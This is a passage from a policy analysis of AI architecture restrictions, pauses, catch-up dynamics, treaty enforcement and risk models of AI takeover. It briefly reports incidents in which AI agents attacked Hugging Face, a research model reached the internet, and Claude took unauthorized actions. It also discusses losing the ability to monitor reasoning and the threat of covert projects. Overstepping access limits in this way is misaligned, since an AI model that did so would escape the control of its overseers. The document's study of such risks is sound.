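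Other estimates are similar. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in Hindustan Times, thinks a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. AI Under Heaven says Chinese equivalents of new American models arrive roughly four to six months later. American companies have begun to block distillation, which may provide a better test. Anthropic says its measures have so far cut the data copiers collect by 90–99%, though it expects them to find ways around the restrictions. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months.

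Once one developer has made a withheld design work and released the result, rivals might therefore need only four to seven months to catch up. This estimate is optimistic for a single architecture, because the Chinese lag reflects a steady flow of models, data and ideas from many sources. The first developer would also have nobody to follow, so it would not get this shortcut.

The figures also weaken the earlier worry that an American restriction would hand the lead to China. ChinaTalk concludes that the US could slow down and still keep its lead more easily than many people think, because Chinese companies would have less to follow. If American companies stopped using an unproven design, Chinese ones would have to find out for themselves whether it worked at scale.

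### A training method adopted late

The spread of reasoning models may be another case. Developers use large amounts of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to teach these models to solve hard problems. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, compares how companies' best models scored over time on Epoch AI's capabilities index. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025.

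The blogger suggests that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training about a year later than OpenAI. If so, Anthropic then moved to a faster steady rate of progress, as OpenAI had, with no extra burst to make up the lost year. It caught up because its rate had been slightly higher all along. After a restriction on a training method like this one ends, progress might therefore speed up without suddenly jumping to where it would have been.

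The data are sparse and noisy, and no rule had held Anthropic back. Many people instead attribute its acceleration to AI systems that help write code.

OpenAI's published measure of how well its models predict text after pretraining shows a sharper change. The measure changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. This resembles a pause followed by a burst, but the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks progress during the apparent pause came mostly from later stages of training. Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement error. Even if the graph is accurate, rapid improvement alone does not show a return to an earlier trend.

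### Pauses that companies and governments have tried

China had a regulatory pause of sorts in 2023. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls that Chinese companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules and granted the first approvals. He says this slowed things down, but doesn't estimate how much ground the companies later recovered. They delayed releases, so they could have kept training better models in the meantime.

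OpenAI interrupted its training twice in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. Smaller training runs and evaluations still continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

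In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure for the lost progress.

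Anthropic suspended its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own. It had resumed most of this training by the start of September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It later postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei expects to make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay.

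Nobody appears to have published a measurement of catch-up after any of these pauses. OpenAI's two stoppages lasted 25 days in total, which is short compared with the usual gap between major models. Anthropic's postponement had not ended by early December, so there was no catch-up to measure yet. Because neither company was withholding a particular architecture, any catch-up would be only indirect evidence about the effects of withholding one.

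Outsiders would also struggle to tell what the companies would have done otherwise. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its pretraining run, and that the company released new models in September and November as usual. It accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because the company disclosed the delay to investors in a document where false statements carry legal risk.

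Experts disagree about how much delay such a pause causes. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates a delay of only two or three days, which would mean that progress catches up almost fully.

Comparing a company's pace before and after a pause would not settle the disagreement, because progress is speeding up anyway and researchers could mistake that acceleration for catch-up. The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR received internal data that included test scores for unreleased models. Researchers with similar access could record a company's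 plans and scores before a pause, then check how far its later models fall short of them.

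## How restrictions end: expiry, repeal, breach and gradual lifting

How fast stored designs come into use also depends on how the restriction ends. It might expire on a set date, or a new government might repeal it. One developer might secretly break it, or an employee might leak a design. Or regulators might lift it in stages.

| Ending | Who gets the designs first | How fast | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
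| Fixed expiry date | Every developer with enough computing power | Very fast, because developers can prepare | Whatever governments have ready by that date |
| Political repeal | Developers in the country that repeals | Fast, but with less preparation | Perhaps none, if testing rules go too |
| Secret breach or leak | One developer, or whoever receives the leak | Fast for a few, with no change for the rest | Only what the rule-breaker chooses |
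| Gradual lifting | Developers with approval | As fast as regulators allow | Tests before each approval |

### Expiry and repeal

If a restriction ends on a fixed date, safety researchers know how long they have to prepare, and a government can insist that tests for the new designs be ready by then. But developers can prepare too, and they could all start their large training runs on that day.

A restriction may also end before its expiry date. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander looks to arms control for precedents. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, three years before the treaty expired. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If an AI restriction collapsed early, safeguards planned for its expiry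 date would come too late.

Repeal gives less warning because its timing depends on politics. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* doubts that political support for a pause would last, since presidents change and the public may lose interest. It also points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips. *The Closing Window* expects AI companies to gain influence and use it to oppose restraint, while people come to depend on AI at work and in their private lives.

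Voters might tolerate an architecture restriction for longer than a complete halt, because the models they use would keep improving. Most of the pressure for repeal would probably come from companies that had a shelved design and stood to gain most from using it. If the law that restricted designs also required safety tests, repealing it would also end the tests. Once one country repealed its restriction, others in the same agreement would have little reason to keep theirs.

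### Breach and leaks

A developer that secretly breaks the rule gets all of the gain that built up under the restriction, while its rivals get none of it. Outsiders can't test its model or learn from its mistakes because they don't know the model exists. The developer still needs enough computing power for a large training run, which is hard to hide if inspectors track chips.

Leaking a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, is more dangerous than leaking only its design, because somebody who obtains the weights can use the model straight away without having to train it. According to *The Closing Window*, training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it. Nobody has a reliable way to prove that a company has deleted every copy of a model. A rule that lets companies train models with forbidden designs, so long as they don't sell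 them, therefore allows them to create files that are worth stealing and almost impossible to get rid of.

### Why gradual lifting turns a jump into a slope

Regulators could instead approve the stored designs one by one, first in small models and then in larger ones. Existing proposals would gradually lift limits on capabilities or computing power in similar ways. In the plan Alexander describes, the United States and China set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. Keep the Future Human proposes an international agency that could lower a limit on computing power to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it once the agency judged this safe.

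The earlier example of a three-year restriction shows how much the pace of release matters. Algorithms normally improve threefold a year, the restriction blocks half of that progress, and a factor of 5.2 is in store when it ends. Suppose research continues at its normal pace and developers put the whole store to use over n years. If g is the normal yearly improvement and S is the stored factor, then during those years:

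yearly improvement in the algorithms people use = g × S^(1/n)

| Time taken to release the store | Yearly improvement during the release |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 15.6-fold |
| 2 years | 6.8-fold |
| 5 years | 4.2-fold |
| Normal progress, for comparison | 3-fold |

After an expiry or a repeal, competition would push developers to move as quickly as they could. If regulators spread the release over five years, progress would still be faster than normal, but people would have far more time to respond to each step. After a secret breach, the figures would apply to a single developer, so outsiders who watched only published models might see no change.

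Gradual lifting works only if regulators approve designs faster than new ones accumulate. In this example, research multiplies the withheld improvement by about 1.7 every year. If regulators released less than that each year, the backlog would grow, and a later expiry or repeal would cause a larger jump than the one they had been trying to avoid.

### Barnett's argument that a pause may never end

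Governments might also keep a restriction in place because they fear the jump that would follow if they lifted it. In the 2023 debate over pausing AI, Matthew Barnett argued that the longer a pause lasts, the more computing power builds up and the larger the jump would be if the pause ended. He argued that people can foresee this, so they might keep extending the pause or lift it only very slowly.

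Barnett was writing about chips, but stored designs would create the same problem. In the example above, if the gains keep multiplying, the store grows from a factor of 5.2 after three years to 27 after six and 243 after ten. Even if regulators spread the release of the ten-year store over five years, algorithms would improve ninefold a year, three times the normal rate. A government that found it too risky to lift the restriction after three years would have more reason to hesitate after ten.

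Barnett's other reason was that nobody can prove an AI system is safe if it might hide its intentions even under close examination. He doubted that developers could provide such proof within decades, let alone six months. Regulators could set a lower standard for lifting an architecture restriction, such as whether people can supervise the new design as well as the approved ones. That would be easier to test, though latent-reasoning designs might still fail the test for a long time.

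In 2023, Barnett put the chance of a long pause at between 10% and 50%, meaning legal restrictions that held back the spread of advanced AI for more than ten years and had no predictable end. Governments might adopt such a ban openly, make rules strict enough to have the same effect, or keep extending a temporary measure. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, for example, Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for what was meant to be three months, and the suspension became part of a plan to give up nuclear power altogether.

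His argument is weaker where it treats very slow lifting as much the same as an indefinite ban. A release spread over five or ten years does end, and it is the best way to avoid the jump. A government that fears the jump might therefore plan a gradual exit early, while the store is still small.

### How earlier moratoria ended

Barnett divides past moratoria into those that people soon lifted and those that became indefinite bans. Three of his examples ended early:

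- In 1974, scientists voluntarily stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. At a conference in Asilomar, California, the following year, they agreed to resume most of this work under safety rules that grew stricter with the risk.
- In 2013, American regulators stopped the company 23andMe from selling reports on customers' genetic health risks. From 2015 they allowed particular tests again, a few at a time.
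- In 2014, the American government paused funding for some gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in 2017 and introduced a special review for risky proposals.

In all three cases, the authorities or the scientists replaced a general moratorium with conditional approval, which is close to gradual lifting. This suggests that a moratorium is easier to end if somebody has worked out what should replace it.

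The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing collapsed in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed tests. Within two months it had set off the largest bomb ever exploded, which suggests that preparations had begun while the moratorium was still in force. Barnett lists the moratorium as one that became permanent, because a treaty banned tests above ground in 1963. This is probably the closest case on the list to a breach that releases stored work, and it also shows that governments can restore a restriction afterwards.

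Many countries still ban human cloning and changing the genes of future children, and Barnett thinks it unclear whether governments will ever lift these bans. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had secretly helped to create gene-edited babies. Other scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sent him to prison, and the bans survived. A restriction can survive a breach that gives the rule-breaker no lasting advantage, but a company or country that secretly built much stronger AI might gain an enormous advantage.

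The list supports Barnett's claim that temporary bans can become permanent, but not his explanation. Moral objections kept the cloning bans in place, and fear of radioactive fallout helped bring about the test ban treaty. Neither the bans nor the treaty depended on worries about a sudden burst of stored progress.

### Restricting the research itself

If lifting a restriction gets more dangerous as designs accumulate, one answer is to stop people from finding new ones. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would do this as part of a wider halt that could last for decades. They argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence pursue human aims, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable.

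MIRI's draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. This is a low ceiling, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations to train. But a limit on computing power gets weaker as algorithms improve, and Barnett thinks it should eventually be possible to train a human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations. To keep the limit useful for decades, governments would also have to slow algorithmic progress.

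The draft agreement would prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. It would allow other research, and people could keep using existing AI systems. A coalition led by the United States and China would check compliance, partly through interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers. The agreement would also require anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in one place (16 were worth about $500,000 in 2025) to keep them in a monitored facility.

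Scher and colleagues list substantial drawbacks to the agreement. People would lose the benefits of better AI, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections could expose sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer. It would also open some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think the present race opens more. They accept that there isn't enough political will for the agreement today.

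Barnett thinks the danger to freedom is much greater. Small experiments and openly published ideas drive much of the progress in algorithms, so stopping it would mean policing what people normally consider free speech. Hardware would keep getting cheaper, so even a ban that made chips eleven times as expensive would lose its effect within about a decade. He tentatively concludes that only a worldwide police state could keep AI paused for more than a few decades.

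The restrictions' narrow scope partly answers this objection, because most computer scientists could carry on as before. But a narrow scope would not help if an important discovery came from research that looked harmless. MIRI's reply also depends on its view of the relative risks, which Barnett does not share. He accepts that a police state would be better than an imminent AI catastrophe, but in 2023 he saw no strong evidence that such a catastrophe was coming.

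### Why research restrictions may fail

*The Closing Window*, also from MIRI, argues that governments would need some limits on research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. Inspectors could keep a register of researchers and interview them regularly, but researchers could move to countries that refused to cooperate. A government might also run a secret programme of its own. Even if it didn't, its rivals might demand proof, and it might be unwilling to let them into classified laboratories.

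One partial reply is that few people can significantly advance the best AI systems, so other countries might notice if many of them disappeared into a secret project. Another is that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite their deep distrust of each other. But inspectors cannot count ideas as they count missiles, because a researcher can carry an idea out of the building in their head.

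Automated research would weaken the first reply. If AI systems can do the research, a secret project doesn't need to recruit well-known scientists, and interviews reveal much less. *The Closing Window* concludes that restraint would become far harder once such systems exist. MIRI's draft is therefore meant to stop progress before then.

A discovery could also make the limits on computing power obsolete. Developers might find a new paradigm (a fundamentally different way of building AI) that needs far less computing power to train. They might also get dangerous capabilities out of a permitted model by letting it work on each problem for longer. *The Closing Window* rates both new paradigms and ordinary algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make the whole world forget an idea. It rates a failure of research restrictions as only difficult to reverse. A government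 could tighten the rules afterward, but it could not recover what had already spread.

If the restrictions on research worked, few designs would accumulate, so a collapse of the agreement would release little algorithmic progress. But the draft lets people keep running existing models, so large numbers of chips would remain in monitored data centres. If the agreement collapsed, the chips' owners could use them for training, and this compute overhang could still cause a jump in AI capabilities.

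### Plan A and published research

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach, allowing computing power to grow and making almost all research public. It describes "Plan A", a detailed scenario in which governments act in time to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends this plan but does not predict it. Rodriguez and Cox report that the paper's authors give something like the plan a 5–20% chance of happening.

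In a scenario Alexander discusses, the United States and China move nearly all AI chips into data centres that each side can inspect. A consortium of countries then tries to get most further progress from larger training runs instead of better algorithms, which lets developers improve models whose reasoning people can still read. In the mid-2030s, they pause at the level of top human experts and spend years on safety research before going further. One reason Alexander gives for not taking much longer than a decade or two is that the deal might fall apart.

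Under the research rules in *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, anyone could see the code, the experiments and almost all the algorithms, and could buy computing time to run their own tests. Model weights and some of the training data would stay secret. Governments would decide which algorithms to ban, and outside experts could check the governments' reasoning instead of trusting AI companies or a few officials.

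Publication should also discourage companies from looking for dangerous designs. At present, each company has a reason to investigate latent reasoning in case a rival does so first. Under Plan A, each company would see any serious attempt by a rival and would have to share its own discoveries. The supplement describes this as a second layer of defence, in addition to direct limits on algorithmic progress. One reader thought the supplement underestimated the advantage of being first to use a new technique, even briefly.

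The supplement estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects under different rules:

| Rule | Share that leaks |
|---|---|
| Almost all research is public | About 67% |
| Researchers work inside a secure zone and can go home | About 47% |
| Researchers stay inside and cannot communicate with outsiders | About 14% |

The estimates are very rough, and the authors say they are not security experts. But if the figures are about right, publishing everything would add only 20 percentage points to the leaks from a secure zone that people can leave. The authors consider bad regulation a greater danger than covert projects, so they accept the extra leaks in return for better public scrutiny.

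They also accept that companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, because they would have to publish the results, and that leading companies and much of the American government would probably dislike sharing algorithms with competitors.

### New paradigms under Plan A

The plan accepts that a new paradigm would immediately reach any covert project and that nobody could undo this. It calls for regulators to steer companies away from ideas that spread easily, such as new architectures, and towards improvements that are harder to copy. These include algorithms that work only with a lot of computing power, software fitted closely to particular chips, and large collections of training tasks.

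A commenter on *AI 2040* considered this inadequate because limits on giant data centres will not help if someone publishes an algorithm efficient enough to create superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wanted to let only researchers with security clearance see advanced work, make sharing it a serious crime, and station Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in China.

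One reply was that this would leave both governments with the algorithm and enough secret computing power to run it. Each would have to trust the other not to run it, which would require much more trust than the original deal. One of the plan's authors added that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to stricter rules if they had enough political support. The commenter accepted that a secret shared by two governments would still be very bad, but thought any delay was worthwhile.

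Another commenter thought such a discovery unlikely because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power, a figure close to the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues. But that figure describes only past progress, and a new paradigm would by definition depart from the past pattern.

Covert projects would also be short of chips. The AI Futures Project thinks that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country using the rest would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. It puts a covert project's chance of success at less than 10% in the scenario and concludes that one would not be worth attempting. A reader replied that China might hide chips anyway, since the deal would slow the United States even if the secret project failed.

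### If the deal breaks down

Plan A would probably make the jump worse if an open breach or a collapse ended the deal. In the scenario, computing power grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times faster. Forethought calculates that an explosion would therefore be 25 times faster (5²) after a breakdown in 2033 than in 2030, and 625 times faster (5⁴) after one in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 could take about two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040.

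The second figure is a rough estimate extrapolated across a 10,000-fold increase in computing power, and some steps may not speed up that much. But the calculation leaves out the stored designs. Researchers publish even the algorithms that governments ban, so a defector could quickly adopt all of them. Plan A's stored designs are public, which makes them easier to study in advance and to use after a breach.

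Publishing algorithms would also change who benefits if a race begins. Forethought worries that Plan A would bring China close to the United States in both computing power and algorithms, putting China in a much stronger position in such a race.

The plan relies on each country's threat to destroy the other's computing power. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working. If one country broke the deal, the other would cut off the messages and bomb the data centres.

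Forethought doubts that this threat would work. A few days' delay in detecting a breach might be too long, and the rule-breaker could copy its models and algorithms elsewhere before the attack. The other country might also decide not to attack, because the rule-breaker could destroy its data centres in return. The fear of retaliation that discourages a nuclear first strike would here discourage a country from enforcing the deal. Enforcement would eventually have to extend to chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy.

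One possible solution is to let highly reliable AI systems carry out the attack automatically. That would make the threat more believable, but an error could destroy much of the world's industry, and people would have to trust AI with weapons before they had finished making it safe.

Some readers suggested dismantling the factories that make advanced chips, to leave far less computing power to misuse. Proponents of Plan A accepted in a reply that this might be as good as their plan or better. But a covert project with 100,000 chips could be decisive in a world that had given up its data centres, though it would matter little in a world full of them.

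### Holding back chips instead of designs

Forethought leans towards reversing Plan A. Governments would stop building computing power and slowly allow better algorithms into use. Fewer designs would go unused, and there would be no large stock of chips ready to use if the deal broke down. The main drawback is that developers would need designs such as latent reasoning sooner, when the readable models that could help make them safe are less capable. Forethought calls this "a big deal", but points out that people will eventually have to learn to supervise such designs unless they want to ban them forever.

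It also argues that starting with algorithms keeps more options open. If latent reasoning turned out to be too dangerous, governments could build more chips and go back to improving readable models. If they started with chips and the threat of destruction proved unreliable, they would have to dismantle valuable data centres and factories, and the owners would resist.

This argument leaves out how hard it is to withdraw a design. *The Closing Window* rates the spread of chips as difficult to reverse and the spread of algorithms as almost impossible to reverse. Governments could forbid latent reasoning after a bad experience, but by then many engineers would know how to make it work, so the ban would shelve a working design instead of an untested one. Forethought suggests reducing leaks with better security and algorithms that need huge clusters or special chips. Those measures would keep small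 covert groups from using the design but would do much less to stop a company or government that already had the computing power.

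## Weighing a faster later period against the time gained

A restriction may slow AI progress at first and speed it up later, and whether this leaves people safer depends partly on where the danger comes from. If the danger comes from having powerful models in use, the delay helps because people live with weaker models in the meantime. But the fast period could undo the benefit of the slow one if the danger comes from advancing too quickly.

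In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) combines both kinds of danger in a mathematical model of an AI laboratory that divides its computing power between several uses. The model does not represent architectures, so applying its results to withheld designs requires extra assumptions. But it shows what each side of the dispute has to believe.

### How the model works

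Capability, F, runs from 0 to 1. At 0, AI can fully automate software engineering. At 1, it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The laboratory has computing power K and spends a share x of it on capability research, which raises F at this speed:

speed = φ(F) × (x × K)^½

Because of the square root, four times as much computing power makes research twice as fast. The factor φ(F) rises tenfold from start to finish, since better AI systems are better researchers, and K doubles every six months. These effects compound, so a laboratory that takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1 covers the upper half of the range in the last three months.

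Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S:

monthly growth of S = σ × y(s)

Here σ is the learning rate when the laboratory devotes its usual 5% of computing power to safety, and y(s) is the boost from devoting a larger share s. Returns diminish quickly, so using all computing power for safety, 20 times the usual share, makes learning only 2.74 times as fast.

The hazard is the chance per month that people irreversibly lose control of AI, if they haven't already:

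hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is state hazard, which accrues every month that a model of capability F operates. The second is step hazard, which comes from advancing to a stronger model. Safety knowledge reduces both in the same proportion. If σ is 0.0861, a month of research at the usual share reduces all later hazard by 8.3%.

Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%.

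### Where the numbers come from

Gan takes his main inputs from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain. The project supposed that AI would take 18 months to cross this range at full speed, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It also supposed that a good system of risk assessments could cut that chance to about 40%.

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, so Gan works backwards from the 40%. He treats the assessment system as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research at its usual level and no growth in computing power. A 75% chance corresponds to an H of 1.386, and a 40% chance to 0.511. Waiting adds 0.018 to H, so a year of research has to reduce the rest of H from 1.386 to 0.493, which requires a σ of 0.0861.

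This learning rate is therefore inferred from a guess. On one reading of the project's example, it is the rate safety research would have to achieve for the example to come true. Other people also start from much lower estimates of the danger. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%.

### A pause in which nobody learns anything

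Gan isolates the effect of catch-up by considering a pause in which safety research achieves nothing, so S stays at zero. The laboratory stops improving its model for δ months while its computing power keeps growing. It restarts with more computing power than it would have had at that stage on its original schedule, so it passes through every later level faster.

During the pause there is no step hazard, but the existing model remains in use, so waiting adds δ × h(F*) to cumulative hazard, where F* is that model's capability.

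The saving comes afterwards. Research speed grows at a rate γ, half the growth rate of computing power. A pause that starts in month z loses an amount of research capacity that, in suitable units, equals

C = e^(γ(z + δ)) − e^(γz)

Take a later level that the laboratory would have reached in month t without the pause. The time it spends there shrinks to a fraction e^(γt) / (e^(γt) + C) of what it would have been, which saves the remaining C / (e^(γt) + C). Adding up these savings over all later levels gives

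change in H = δ × h(F*) − total over later levels of [original state hazard × C / (e^(γt) + C)]

Step hazard does not affect the comparison, because the laboratory makes the same total capability gain either way. If it advances twice as fast, it faces twice the step hazard per month for half as many months.

For a 12-month pause at the start, computing power quadruples and C is 1. The laboratory restarts at twice its original speed for that level and is still about 1.35 times as fast by the end. It finishes roughly five months late, recovering about seven of the 12 months.

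Waiting adds only 0.0282 to H, because the first model is not very dangerous, while faster progress afterwards reduces H by 0.201. The probability of a catastrophe therefore falls by 4.72 percentage points, from 75% to about 70%, even though nobody learned anything. Pausing later is worse, because the laboratory has to wait with a more dangerous model. A pause that starts in month 12.8 leaves the risk unchanged, and any later pause raises it. A pause in month 15 raises it by 7.7 percentage points.

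This formalizes the defenders' argument that a delay never leaves people with stronger AI than they would have had. From the start of the pause until the original finishing date, the paused laboratory has a weaker model than it would have had without the pause. Critics see catch-up as the problem, but in Gan's analysis it helps by shortening the time spent with very dangerous models before AI reaches the top level. Gan assumes that the danger stops at that level, perhaps because AI that is still under control then helps to align its successors.

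The result holds only if state hazard rises steeply with capability. If every model were equally dangerous to operate, the pause would raise the risk by adding five months of exposure. The size of the benefit also depends on how the hazards are scaled. Gan lowers the underlying hazards to keep the full-speed risk at 75% when research achieves nothing. With the original hazards, the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 99.6%, and the pause lowers it by only 0.46 percentage points.

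Slowing down throughout is worse than pausing if nobody learns. When Gan limits capability research to 7.7% of computing power, the laboratory spends longer at every level, including the dangerous ones, and the risk rises by 5.4 points. An architecture restriction falls somewhere between a pause and a constant slowdown, because approved models keep improving, but more slowly than they otherwise would, and the catch-up comes later. Without any learning, a restriction that slowed AI mainly at dangerous levels could do harm even if lifting it caused no sudden jump.

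### If speed itself adds danger

All of this assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed. Gan acknowledges that if the hazard rose more than proportionally, faster catch-up could add risk, and he identifies this as the worry about overhang.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study the same question for technology in general. They find that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may be high, because some dangerous technology already exists. Further development can speed up protective technologies, and makes society richer and more willing to pay for safety. In an earlier version of the paper (2024), they also say that faster development reduces the time spent at each level of technology. The saving in Gan's pause works the same way.

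They also describe the exception that matters for an overhang, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary. If acceleration only brings risky experiments forward, their total risk stays the same. But if the hazard is "strictly convex in the rate of experimentation", meaning that each increase in speed adds more danger than the last, faster growth raises that risk. There may then be a best speed, which is still above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk.

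A limit on how fast people can check new models would make the hazard convex. Suppose safety teams can properly test ten major changes a month and catch many of the problems in them. If the number of changes rises from ten to 40, 30 go untested, so the danger may rise far more than fourfold. But it could also rise less than fourfold. If the 40 designs share the same flaw, the thirtieth may add little danger beyond the first, and AI systems might run many of the tests in parallel. Neither paper includes a measurement that would show which effect is stronger for AI.

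### A break-even calculation

The following illustrative calculation is original to this report but uses Gan's learning rate. It shows how much extra time for safety research would offset the additional step risk from a burst of progress.

Suppose the step hazard per month is proportional to speed to the power p. Gan's model has p = 1, so the hazard is proportional to speed. With p = 2, doubling the speed quadruples the monthly hazard. If developers make the same capability gain r times faster, they face r^p times the monthly hazard for 1/r as many months, so the total step risk is multiplied by r^(p−1).

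A delay of D months adds σ × m × D to safety knowledge, where m is the boost from any extra computing power for safety research. Only a share R of this knowledge may still work on the later models. The delay breaks even when

r^(p−1) × e^(−σ × m × R × D) = 1

which gives

D = (p − 1) × ln r / (σ × m × R)

The table shows how many months of delay offset a fourfold increase in speed when σ is 0.0861. Gan gives an m of 2.16 for moving all the computing power normally used for capability research into safety.

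| How step hazard rises with speed | Usual safety research (m = 1), all knowledge transfers | Usual safety research, half transfers | Extra safety research (m = 2.16), all transfers | Extra safety research, half transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion (p = 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p = 1.5 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 7.5 |
| As the square (p = 2) | 16 | 32 | 7.5 | 15 |
| As the cube (p = 3) | 32 | 64 | 15 | 30 |

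Extra safety research makes a large difference, but an architecture restriction doesn't provide it automatically. Companies can keep using their computing power to improve approved models, so m would stay near 1 unless the rule also required them to spend more on safety.

The resulting delay in AI capabilities is also much shorter than the restriction. In the earlier example of a three-year restriction with a stored factor of 5.2, the approved models end up only about seven months behind where AI would otherwise have been. Safety researchers therefore have about seven extra months before developers pass the first capability levels after the release. This extra time shrinks as developers catch up, and falls to zero if they catch up completely.

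If the release takes a year, overall progress runs at about 1.6 times its normal speed. With p = 2 and full transfer, the break-even delay is then five and a half months, which only about the first quarter of the jump reaches. If developers use up the whole store in ten weeks, progress runs at about four times its normal speed. The break-even delay is then 16 months, which no part of the jump reaches.

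The formula leaves out state hazard. Moving four times faster cuts the time at each level to a quarter, so if the two kinds of hazard are equal at normal speed, as in Gan's scenario, the total hazard over those levels rises 2.1-fold instead of fourfold. The break-even delay then falls from 16 months to about nine. For the year-long release, it falls to little more than one month, and most of the jump would pass that threshold. On the other hand, the formula also ignores people's exposure to the existing models during the delay.

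It also assumes that the learning rate stays constant and that one number can describe how much knowledge transfers. It leaves out the benefits people miss while they wait and the danger of one developer gaining a large lead. Most importantly, nobody has estimated p, and whether a fast release is much worse than a slow one depends largely on p.

### Why a new architecture may waste some of the learning

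Transfer of safety knowledge, R, is the share of protection learned on one kind of model that still works on a later or different kind. Gan includes a version in which this knowledge fades gradually as capability rises. Switching architectures could instead cause a sudden loss, even if capability does not rise. For instance, a change to latent reasoning would end the monitoring of written reasoning. Tools for interpreting a model's internal numbers might also need rebuilding if the new design arranged those numbers differently.

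Tests of a model's behaviour and good data centre security would still work, so R is likely to be well above zero. But nobody knows its value for any particular change of architecture.

The loss applies to everything researchers know, including what they learned before the restriction. In Gan's scenario, 18 months of ordinary safety research builds a stock of 1.55, which reduces hazard to 21% of its unprotected level. If half of that stock stopped working on the day of a switch, hazard would rise to 46%, more than twice as high. The company's new system would be more dangerous than the old one even if it were no more capable.

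Developers would have made the same switch earlier without a restriction, so the restriction does not cause this loss. But during the restriction, researchers study approved designs instead of the new one, and only a share R of what they learn carries over to the new design. If both kinds of research are equally productive, researchers end up knowing less about the new design than they would have without the restriction.

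The same learning rate can be used to estimate how much relevant knowledge is lost. Usual safety research adds 3.1 to the stock over three years. If half of that transfers to the new models, the restriction reduces relevant knowledge by 1.55, so the new models would be almost five times as hazardous as they would have been on the same date without it. This may be the critics' best argument, because it holds even if speed adds no danger.

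Defenders of the restriction can reply that researchers may learn more slowly from a design that hides its reasoning. If they learn at a fraction q of the normal rate, the restriction leaves them with more useful knowledge when R is greater than q, and with less when R is smaller. For example, if half of what they learn on readable models carries over (R = 1/2), but they learn from latent models at only a third of the normal rate (q = 1/3), they gain more by studying the readable models. The comparison may go against the restriction if a new design is just as easy to study, but then there would be little safety reason to withhold it.

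### What transfer does to the value and timing of a pause

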